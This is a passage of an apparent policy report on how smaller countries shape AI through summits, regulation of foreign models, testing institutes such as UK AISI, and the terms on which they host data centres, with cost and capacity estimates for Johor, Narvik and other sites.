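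China has spent years turning its World AI Conference from a trade fair into a diplomatic event. At the 2025 conference it published a 13-point plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). At the 2026 conference, less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, Xi gave the keynote speech and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding countries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy joined and that the organisation runs alongside the UN process rather than within it.

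The United States worked through the G20, which it chaired in 2026. On 2 September the group's innovation ministers agreed on a statement that favoured innovation and training for workers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presents the statement as the start of an American answer to Shanghai, although China's representatives also joined the consensus.

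Smaller countries benefit somewhat from this rivalry because both powers now court them. But a neutral host has to compete for the attention of leaders who can hold their own meetings at home, where they control the agenda, the guest list and the draft text. The Geneva meeting could bring together nearly every government in the world, but Xi appeared at the one in Shanghai.

### What hosts gain and what they pay

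Investment is the easiest gain for a host to announce. France declared €109 billion of planned investment in AI around the Paris summit. India reported more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for technology start-ups, according to IAPS. The infrastructure figure is close to the $286 billion of private investment in American AI in all of 2025, so companies will presumably spend it over many years, if they spend all of it. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, together announced about $210 billion during the week of the New Delhi summit. They did not need a summit to persuade them to invest in India, and companies can use such events to announce plans they already had.

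Hosting costs little by comparison. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on its summit, mostly from existing budgets. A summit on the Indian scale must cost far more, and it also gives critics more attention. Indian organisers faced complaints that they had excluded civil-society groups from the main discussions, and they had to deal with an Indian university that had presented a Chinese robot dog as its own work. Chinese commentators saw the dog as a sign of how far India was behind.

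Countries often host summits to improve their reputation. Swiss minister Albert Rösti first suggested a summit in Switzerland during the Paris meeting, calling it a good way "to position Switzerland", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. A country may also have a practical interest in the subject. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Singapore's minister compared AI with aviation. Singapore builds no aircraft, but it runs a busy airport, so it has to care how other countries make and maintain aircraft.

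Hosts also gain a place in the next round of summits. Britain helped to run the Seoul summit, India co-chaired the Paris one, and Switzerland worked with India while preparing its bid. These roles have not given any of them a place in the US-China dialogue.

### Has the series been worth it?

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats the summits as the central venue for international work on governing AI. There is a fair case for this view, since the British summit was the first meeting at which the United States and China signed a joint warning about frontier models. Britain deserves much of the credit because it chose the subject and insisted on inviting China. The series also produced a scientific review that has continued after the government that commissioned it left office, and a set of public company promises that outsiders can compare with the companies' later conduct.

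Alanoca and Okolo think the summit series has drifted from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. The names reflect this change, as the AI Safety Summit became the Action Summit and then the Impact Summit. Hosts contributed to the shift, because finance ministries prefer investment pledges to warnings. But the new American government also disliked global rules, and it would probably have refused to sign in 2026 if the host had insisted on thresholds.

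This may not have been much of a loss, because the declarations are not binding and the clearest change in conduct came from the companies' promises, which did not need a US or Chinese signature. Chatham House recommends working out solutions in smaller meetings of experts and taking them to the big summits only once they have support. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to have two tracks, so that a growing public event does not crowd out the work on frontier AI, and a permanent secretariat. The secretariat could also have kept asking the eight companies whose frameworks were missing to provide them after South Korea and France had finished hosting.

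### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold its summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the convention centre where the UN Dialogue met. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government says it has left the framework open because the technology moves fast. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the programme and recruit senior guests. Preparatory events, called the "Road to Geneva", will let governments, companies and researchers propose ideas. Sponsors may contribute money but are to have no influence.

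Gianotti's appointment could help with scientists, since CERN depends on cooperation between many governments. The theme is less promising, because almost any government or company could endorse it without doing anything. The timing is also unhelpful, because the second UN Dialogue will take place in New York in May, only a month earlier, and many of the same ministers will have just given their speeches there.

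Switzerland could still repeat what worked in Seoul by asking each frontier developer to let an outside reviewer check whether it follows its own framework, and to publish the result before the United Arab Emirates hosts the next summit in 2028. Anthropic and G42 have already accepted the principle of outside review. G42 is based in the UAE, which would be holding the other developers to the deadline.

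## Regulating and testing models built elsewhere

Any country where people use AI can set rules for the companies that supply it, whereas a summit host can only ask developers for promises. A smaller country can decide what a developer must do before selling a model there, what its ministries will buy, and which models its experts test, although it cannot control how an American or Chinese developer trains a model.

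### What a government can do about a foreign model

The EU sets conditions that developers must meet to sell their models there. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. As Schwab and colleagues describe, the Office can demand information, run its own tests, fine the developer, and restrict or withdraw the model.

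Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Japan's 2026 guideline for ministries that buy generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update, but it binds only companies that sell to the government. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates instead reaches AI suppliers through their customers, telling banks to have outside specialists review the suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

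A government can test a model without passing a law if the developer has published the weights, because anyone can download them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Published results like these can put off customers or alert regulators. Closed models are harder to test, because an institute can use the public version but needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or with its safeguards removed.

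### When a local rule changes the model everywhere

Scholars call the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". After the EU tightened its data protection law in 2018, many companies rebuilt their systems for handling personal data. Once they had paid for the new systems, they had little reason to keep weaker ones for other markets.

Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that the AI Act will have the same effect. A company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller risk assessments and disclosures for Europe than for other markets, which costs little compared with building the model. By contrast, Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

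Which of them is right depends on what a rule demands. Suppose an EU rule forces a developer to retrain a model to stop it helping with a dangerous task, at a cost of $50 million. Keeping the old version for the rest of the world would cost another $20 million a year. The developer will sell the retrained model everywhere unless doing so would reduce its profits outside Europe by more than $20 million a year. If the rule only requires a report that costs $1 million, the developer has no reason to change the model. And if a country where it earns $5 million a year demands the $50 million retraining, it will probably leave that market.

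Developers can often avoid retraining a model, because many safeguards are filters around it that they can switch on for one country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italy's order changed what OpenAI did, but mainly for users in Europe.

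Christoph's and Iradukunda's views are closer than they first appear. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually require changes to the model itself if the EU spells them out early enough. So far the EU has not been very specific. The code largely leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, it binds only those that sign, and no official technical standard yet exists for general-purpose models. A developer that signs will probably run one set of tests for all its markets, since it has one model to test. But many of the largest developers had already promised such tests in Seoul, so the tests alone would not show that the EU had caused them.

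### What twenty jurisdictions have put in their rules

Most governments have not tried to do what the EU does. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty AI middle powers, counting the EU as one, for rules on general-purpose AI. They split each document into provisions and recorded who had to act, at what stage, how firm the wording was and whether the document had legal force. An AI model proposed many of these classifications, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence. By 30 July 2026 they had 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 absences.

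They looked at four areas of governance, which together run from predicting harm to reporting it.

| Area | What the provisions ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A judgement of whether models could cause severe harm across a sector or society | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Tests of a model, or checks of claims about it | 90 of 136 allow or require self-assessment, and most set no pass mark |
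| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans on certain uses, capabilities or outcomes, and ways to detect breaches | 56% of the 127 bans do not mention detection |
| Serious incident reporting | Notice to an authority after severe harm | Only three of 27 set both a deadline and a penalty |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions are active in at least three areas, or fifteen if subnational rules are excluded, as in the study's conclusion. But only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have none. Britain has twelve, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

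Schwab and colleagues' main finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, yet they also list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law among the binding evaluation rules that apply to developers. That article only requires providers of high-impact AI to try to get certified in advance, which may be why the main finding excludes it. Korea also has binding duties to assess and manage risk, which apply to models that reach a threshold of 10^26 training operations and meet two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not these Korean ones. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with mandatory duties for developers, but none has passed.

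Eleven jurisdictions have each set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The others can publish a worrying result but cannot order a developer to respond.

The study maps rules but cannot show whether companies obey the binding ones or ignore the voluntary ones. Its interviews suggest that a rule's legal status can be a misleading guide to whether companies follow it. An expert on Japan said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, companies at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. Companies changed their conduct without a law, although the change affected the shops' chatbots rather than the underlying models.

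The sample is also not representative, because the team chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and the languages its members could read. The team based its definitions largely on EU, OECD and G7 texts, which helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete. It excluded defence and national security, where some governments may have stricter unpublished rules.

### Tran's case for trusted go-betweens

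A country with weak rules might still gain influence if both the US and China trusted its judgement. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) starts from the fact that not even a large model's developer can fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Different methods of explaining the same answer can contradict each other. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore rely instead on procedures such as audits and certificates, much as medicines regulators approve a drug based on trials without knowing exactly how it works.

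Tran argues that influence goes to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Since the United States and China cannot check each other's systems, a technically capable country with ties to both could certify systems and translate between the two countries' rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes a different strategy for each of three examples.

South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States as an ally and for chipmaking equipment. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, Seoul obtained waivers that let them keep receiving American equipment without a licence for each shipment. Tran sees the waivers as a way to gain time. They gave Korea some, but Washington announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw them. Tran also cites Korea's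 trusted status under an American framework for chip exports, but the Trump administration scrapped that framework in May 2025. Korea protected its companies' factories for a while, but neither power changed how it builds or governs AI as a result.

Singapore works with different partners on different tasks without joining a bloc, an approach Tran calls selective alignment. It can do this more easily than Korea because its strengths are data centres, undersea cables and rule-writing, which limit its choice of partners less than chip factories would. It published an AI governance framework in 2019 and has kept updating it, drawing on OECD principles, international technical standards and Southeast Asian data rules. According to Tran, industry groups have used the framework as a template.

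India tries to change how other governments describe the problem, a role Tran calls normative intermediation. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it pushed for development and inclusion to be considered alongside safety and security, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations. Tran expected India's 2026 summit to extend this role. The US and China both endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, but India had left out anything that required them to act.

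Tran acknowledges that three cases cannot establish a full causal theory, that the countries may not have chosen these strategies deliberately, and that the paper covers companies only briefly. The larger gap is that none of the cases includes a certificate that Washington accepted for a Chinese system or that Beijing accepted for an American one.

### Looking for a translation that reaches China

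Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a voluntary testing framework in which a company runs technical tests and answers questions about how it manages AI. In October 2023, Singapore and the American standards agency, NIST, published a table that matches items in AI Verify with items in NIST's own voluntary framework for managing AI risk. A company that has recorded how it tests for bias under one framework can use the same evidence for the other.

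This translation is useful, but it is between two friendly governments. No similar table appears to link AI Verify, or any other third country's framework, to both American and Chinese rules. Some Chinese rules would be hard to match. For example, public chatbots in China must pass a security assessment that covers political content, and NIST's framework has no equivalent.

The nearest thing to a shared rulebook is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. China has adopted it as a national standard, American developers such as Anthropic hold certificates for it, and Singapore has mapped AI Verify onto it. But both powers take part in international standards bodies directly, so they did not need Singapore's help to reach a shared standard. The standard also covers only how a company manages AI, not whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

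Singapore came closer in 2026 with its report on managing AI agents, which drew on American and Chinese rules. But the report is only advisory, and neither the US nor China has agreed to accept it as proof of anything.

### What the institutes contribute and what they get to test

Ten governments cooperate on testing through a network of AI institutes founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

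Members without frontier labs mostly contribute methods, languages and staff. In the first joint test, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same Meta model with Singapore's software, Moonshot, and Britain's, Inspect. According to Singapore AISI, they recorded their settings to see how differences in method affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a later exercise that checked whether safeguards work in languages such as Farsi, Malay and Telugu. Singapore and Britain each led half of a third exercise, on AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), its main purpose was to improve testing methods rather than judge the models.

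Members do not have equal influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in the language exercise, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff marked the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the analysis. Singapore built the tools and ran both models, and the records do not show that Kenya chose the models, had direct access to them or decided what to measure. The developers had already published the weights of both models, so the results could not have affected the decision to release them.

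The first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on a NIST document and refers readers to Singaporean and British tools. It covers tests that software can mark, and leaves out attacks on safeguards and most questions about agents. Individual institutes have filled in some of the detail. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a Canadian paper that recommends testers publish as much as they safely can, holding back only details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil later tests. It also lists a French paper on what to test first when time and access are short.

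Britain gets much deeper access than Kenya. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed, so the institute could look for ways to misuse them for biological weapons. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, policy enforcement and filter training, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

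These fixes are the clearest case of a foreign government's tests changing what a frontier developer does. OpenAI might have found some of the flaws without AISI, since its own staff and CAISI were also testing its systems, but AISI brought specialists in both biology and attacks on AI. No developer appears to have publicly delayed or cancelled a model because of a foreign institute's results.

Britain's access to new models depends on goodwill, including the US government's. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

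Washington reversed the request after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. But when asked whether the access would last, he said that countries relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. September's dispute makes that harder to believe. Beijing has little reason to see the institute as neutral when it tests Chinese models jointly with the American government and needs Washington's consent for early access to American ones.

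A law might strengthen AISI's position. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out making it compulsory, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If testing were compulsory, Britain could stop a company from selling a model that AISI had not tested. But if Washington told the company not to share the model with AISI, British users would go without it until one government gave way.

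## What it takes to attract a data centre and what the country earns

Few countries could build a testing institute like Britain's, but many have land and some spare electricity, which AI companies need in growing amounts. The companies care more about how soon they can get the electricity than about its price. A large data centre can bring billions of dollars of investment, but most of that money goes back abroad to pay for chips.

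### How a company chooses a site

Data centre developers usually ask first about firm power, which is electricity available at every hour whatever the weather. A country with surplus electricity can still be unable to offer firm power at a given site, because the lines and substations needed to deliver it take years to build. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI firms, wants a site of up to 1 gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, at Hemnes in northern Norway. The queue for grid capacity there is so full that another applicant would have to drop out before Nscale could get capacity, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026).

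Malaysia promotes itself to data centre developers on speed. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), has cut the wait for a grid connection from 36 months to as little as 12, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TNB pledged to connect every approved data centre within a year. Malaysia needs this speed because the fastest American developers also move quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt within 12 months.

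Some countries' power systems are too small for large data centres. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to a gigawatt. Kenya's peak electricity demand was then about 2.2 gigawatts.

Land costs little compared with the buildings and equipment on it, so it rarely determines where a data centre is built. Cooling is more of a constraint, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Cold air helps, and data centres in warm countries often evaporate water instead. AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors East Asian economies, estimates that a 100-megawatt site cooled this way uses about 4.2 million litres of water a day.

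The company also needs fibre-optic links, and the quality it needs depends on the work. Training needs thousands of chips close together, but those chips can be far from users. The developer can send the training data in advance, and the finished model is small by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under three minutes. Experiments can also run in remote places, and they use more compute than final training runs, which Epoch AI found accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers.

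Distance matters more for serving users than for training. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds to each exchange. Somebody who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice the delay, but a voice assistant starts to feel slow, and an AI agent that queries a company's database 300 times during one task loses at least six seconds. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, can therefore do almost any kind of AI work for Singapore's banks, while northern Norway is better suited to training and other work that can wait. Some customers must also keep personal data inside a particular country.

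Permits, taxes and politics come next, and they can cost more than the electricity. Investors who fear a change of government or a new tax will demand higher returns. The last requirement is permission to import the chips, because American export controls cover the most advanced ones and a data centre is of little use without them.

### What cheap power is worth

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. It assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to electricity use, and that power costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour. On these assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $590 million. Electricity is therefore 7% of the total yearly cost of about $8.5 billion, which includes the yearly share of the buildings and machines.

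The chips account for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of building at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI spreads the hardware's price over its working life at 24% a year, which includes the cost of capital. That is $7.2 billion a year, twelve times the electricity bill.

Suppose a country offers power $50 per megawatt-hour cheaper than the American average. This is a big discount, but northern Norway's wholesale prices have been low enough in recent years to make it conceivable. The table compares the discount with other events that could affect the same site.

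| Change at a 1-gigawatt site | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs $50 less per megawatt-hour | Saves about $355 million a year |
| Lenders want 10% instead of 7% on five-year loans for the servers | Costs about $600 million a year |
| Installed servers wait a month for power | Costs about $600 million |
| The host charges a 10% import duty on the servers | Costs $3 billion at the start |

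Leaving the servers idle for a month costs as much as a year's electricity. These figures are rough, and estimates of the hardware's price vary. The brokerage Bernstein puts the whole site at $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia has spoken of $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein attributes a little under 60% of its figure, or about $20 billion, to computing hardware. Even at that price, the servers would cost eight times as much each year as the electricity. The assumed lifespan of the hardware also affects the annual cost more than the power price does. Epoch AI's total rises to $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

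If power were delayed, a careful company would not have servers sitting idle, because it would order them to arrive when the power does, but it would still lose income. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that Nscale has a $45 billion contract to supply about 460 megawatts of capacity for six years, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The contract is worth $7.5 billion a year. At Epoch AI's costs, a site of this size would cost about $3.9 billion a year to own and run, leaving a margin of roughly $300 million a month. Power at $50 less per megawatt-hour would save Nscale about $980 million over the six years, but a delay of a little over three months would cancel that saving. Nscale probably pays more for capital than the large American companies in Epoch AI's model, so its margin may be thinner. Even with half the margin, a delay of about six and a half months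 would cancel the saving.

Delays of that length are common. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were at least three months late last year, as Jim and Azhar of Reuters reported in July 2026.

Chatham House gives price more weight, writing that the cost of energy "can make or break commercial AI deployment". This seems right only for expensive power. At $250 per megawatt-hour, roughly what British industry has paid in recent years, the gigawatt site's costs would rise by about $1.2 billion a year, or 14%, and a company might well choose another country to avoid that. Cheap electricity mostly matters when a company is choosing between sites that it can build equally quickly and supply with imported chips equally freely. Chatham House's other claim, that energy may become the main bottleneck for AI, fits these figures better because it is about how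 much power a company can get.

A tariff change in July 2025 may raise Malaysian data centres' electricity bills by 10–14%, according to Vichyanond's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). In Epoch AI's model, a 14% increase would add only 1% to total costs. The country's data centres drew 117% more power in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, The Star reported in *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). Their owners had committed to most of those sites before the tariff change, so this growth is only weak evidence that higher bills don't deter investment, but applications have kept coming in.

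### Announced capacity and working machines

Governments like to announce megawatts, and many of those megawatts arrive late or never. The gap was very different in three places.

| Place | Announced | In place |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 8,542 megawatts in the pipeline | 1,110 megawatts live in 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 megawatts, with 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Buildings for 100 megawatts under construction, due in 2027 |
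| Cerrillos, Chile | A $200 million Google centre | Nothing: Google dropped the design in 2024 |

Johor owes much of its data centre boom to Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Companies that wanted to be near Singapore could no longer build there, and Jim and Azhar estimate that $35 billion of investment went to Johor as a result. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all came. Johor already had cheap land and power before 2019, but most Malaysian data centres were then around Kuala Lumpur. The state now has about 80% of the country's working capacity, according to AMRO.

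The pipeline figure for Johor comes from the consultancy Knight Frank, as reported in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). It deserves some scepticism, because AMRO expects the whole of Malaysia to have 3 or 4 gigawatts by 2029, less than half of what developers have announced for Johor alone. Electricity contracts are also a poor guide to how much electricity data centres use. By March 2026 TNB had connected 36 projects entitled to draw up to 4.5 gigawatts in total, and they were drawing 1.05. Some of this gap is normal, since an operator reserves its maximum and then fills the halls over several years. Only 0.7% of Johor's finished colocation space, where several customers rent room in one building, was vacant.

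The plan for a data centre in Narvik, Norway, changed before the first building was finished. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a site with cheap hydropower and a cool climate, built by Nscale and jointly owned with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. The site was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as its first customer. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had not concluded a deal. OpenAI had wanted about half of the site's 230 megawatts, according to Quartz (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, agreed to rent a further 30,000 chips there, starting in 2027.

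By September the contractor Hent had agreed to build three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts, due for completion in 2027 (Fenstad 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Norway still got its data centre because another American company wanted the space, but the announcement naming a famous lab had been a poor guide to who would come, or when.

Nscale's contract with Anthropic went to West Virginia. The site there will have its own gas-fired power station and should start running in late 2027 (Sævold, 2026, *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*). Norwegian hydropower is cheaper and cleaner, but Nscale could not get hundreds of megawatts of it by that date without moving up the grid queue. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to stay in the United States, such as security. OpenAI had also put its Stargate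 project in Britain on hold (Knobloch, *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*). It therefore stepped back from both Britain, which has some of Europe's most expensive industrial electricity, and a region of Norway with some of the cheapest, so the price of power does not easily explain both decisions.

The Chilean project failed over water. In 2020 the authorities approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could have drawn up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. Residents objected during a long drought. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and told officials to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced it would start again with an air-cooled design. Air cooling was already available in 2020, so the government might have saved Google four years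 by requiring it then.

### What the host earns

A 1-gigawatt data centre costs $44 billion to build. About $30 billion of that goes to computing hardware, and almost none of this money stays in the host country. The other $14 billion covers construction, land, cooling and electrical equipment. Local builders can earn a good part of it, but AMRO notes that Malaysia imports much of the cooling and networking equipment too.

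Data centres employ few people once they are built. AMRO finds that a working data centre often has only 30 to 50 full-time staff. Johor's chief minister said that the state's 42 approved projects, worth RM164 billion (about $39 billion), would create more than 6,000 high-quality jobs, The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported in August 2025. At 50 people each, 42 data centres would employ 2,100. Some projects include several buildings, and the chief minister's figure may also count suppliers, but even 6,000 jobs would work out at about $6.5 million of investment per job.

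Electricity is the largest thing a host sells to a data centre each year, so a discount on it is expensive. Suppose the gigawatt site consists of ten buildings with 50 staff each. The $50 discount would cost the electricity supplier, or the taxpayers behind it, about $355 million a year compared with selling at full price, which is $710,000 for each job. This is a real loss only if someone else would have bought the power at full price, which may not be the case for a remote dam with weak transmission lines.

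From 2017, Sweden offered a similar subsidy by charging data centres almost no electricity tax. The government ended the exemption in July 2023, when the ordinary rate was about 39 öre per kilowatt-hour. For the gigawatt site, the exemption would have been worth about $260 million a year. Microsoft still announced in June 2024 that it would spend $3.2 billion on data centres in Sweden. If companies would invest without a tax break, the break simply transfers public money to their shareholders. Malaysia, which offers tax incentives and investment allowances, could examine whether the same applies there.

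The host country does get some less visible benefits. AMRO points out that running a data centre brings more local income than building one, through maintenance, leasing and utilities, and that cloud services sold abroad count as exports. The Malaysian utility TNB has gained customers who use power day and night. The larger hope is that software companies will grow up around the sites, but these companies need engineers more than a data centre nearby, and Malaysian employers already compete with Singapore for engineers.

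### When the grid and the neighbours object

Data centres can quickly take a large share of a small country's electricity. In Ireland, they used 5% of metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, more than all urban homes combined. The 2024 total was about 7 terawatt-hours, roughly what a single 1-gigawatt AI site would use in a year.

The Irish grid operator responded by effectively refusing new data centres around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator set out how others could connect. A new data centre must have generators or batteries on or near its site that can match its demand, and eventually meet 80% of its yearly electricity use from new Irish renewable projects. A company that accepts these terms must build much of its own power supply, which seems worthwhile only if it badly wants to be in Ireland.

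Malaysia could go the same way. The energy ministry projects that data centres will use 7% of the country's electricity this year and could use up to 31% by 2035, according to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in June 2026 that Malaysia had enough power stations for the near future but that transmission lines were a constraint in Johor.

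People who live near the sites have started to complain. In February 2026, residents of Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, protested against a 300-megawatt complex being built by the Chinese company ZDATA. Jim and Azhar describe it as part of the first such protests in Malaysia. Some residents had noticed low water pressure, although ZDATA said its site was not the cause and used only treated wastewater. Others complained about dust, and the land developer opened two free car washes for them. One resident had bought a house for its view of green hills, which the builders had since levelled.

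Malaysia has become choosier about data centres. Johor has banned the two most water-intensive types, which can need up to 50 million litres a day. Officials now reject nearly 30% of proposals for failing to meet water and electricity standards, according to IntelliNews' *Malaysia shifts from Singapore overflow hub to regional AI data centre powerhouse*. Since February the government has also restricted new data centres that are not for AI. Jim and Azhar quote a property analyst who already sees more interest in Thailand, which suggests that companies may go elsewhere if Malaysia raises its standards too far.

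### Terms that keep more of the value

Singapore has gone furthest in choosing its data centres. When it ended its pause in 2022, it invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity, at first about 60 megawatts. Applicants had to keep the electricity used for cooling and other overheads to at most 30% of what their computers used, a demanding standard in a hot climate, and show what else they would bring to the economy. In 2023 the government picked Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese company GDS and a group made up of AirTrunk and ByteDance, and raised the total to about 80 megawatts. A further round, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts and asked applicants to get half their power from green sources.

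Singapore is the clearest case of a small country enforcing its terms, because companies that did not meet them got no capacity. Few other countries could do the same, because companies want to be in Singapore for its banks and undersea cables, and those it turned away could build in Johor, an hour away. A country that offers only cheap power is in a much weaker position to set terms.

It is easier to make data centres pay for the grid, as Malaysia does. Data centres there sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for an agreed amount of electricity whether they use it or not. The contracts run for the first five years of operation and let the utility TNB recover all it has spent, according to the brokerage RHB Research, quoted in The Star's *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth* (2026). This protects households if a data centre never reaches full capacity. If the data centres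 leave after ten years, it may protect households less from the cost of new gas-fired power stations, which last for decades.

Such contracts also discourage speculators. In 2025 regulators in Ohio required new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect to the utility AEP Ohio fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. A country with a long queue could use the same rule to identify the real projects.

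A data centre's waste heat can warm nearby buildings, but this is harder to do at scale. Meta's data centre in Odense, Denmark, has supplied the city's heating network since 2020, and Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires new data centres to pass on at least 10% of their heat from July 2026, with the minimum rising later. The heat needs to be used nearby, and a town of 10,000 homes, each needing 15 megawatt-hours a year, could use only about 2% of the heat from a gigawatt site. Heat reuse therefore suits a medium-sized data centre next to a cold city, but not one in Johor, where the climate is hot.

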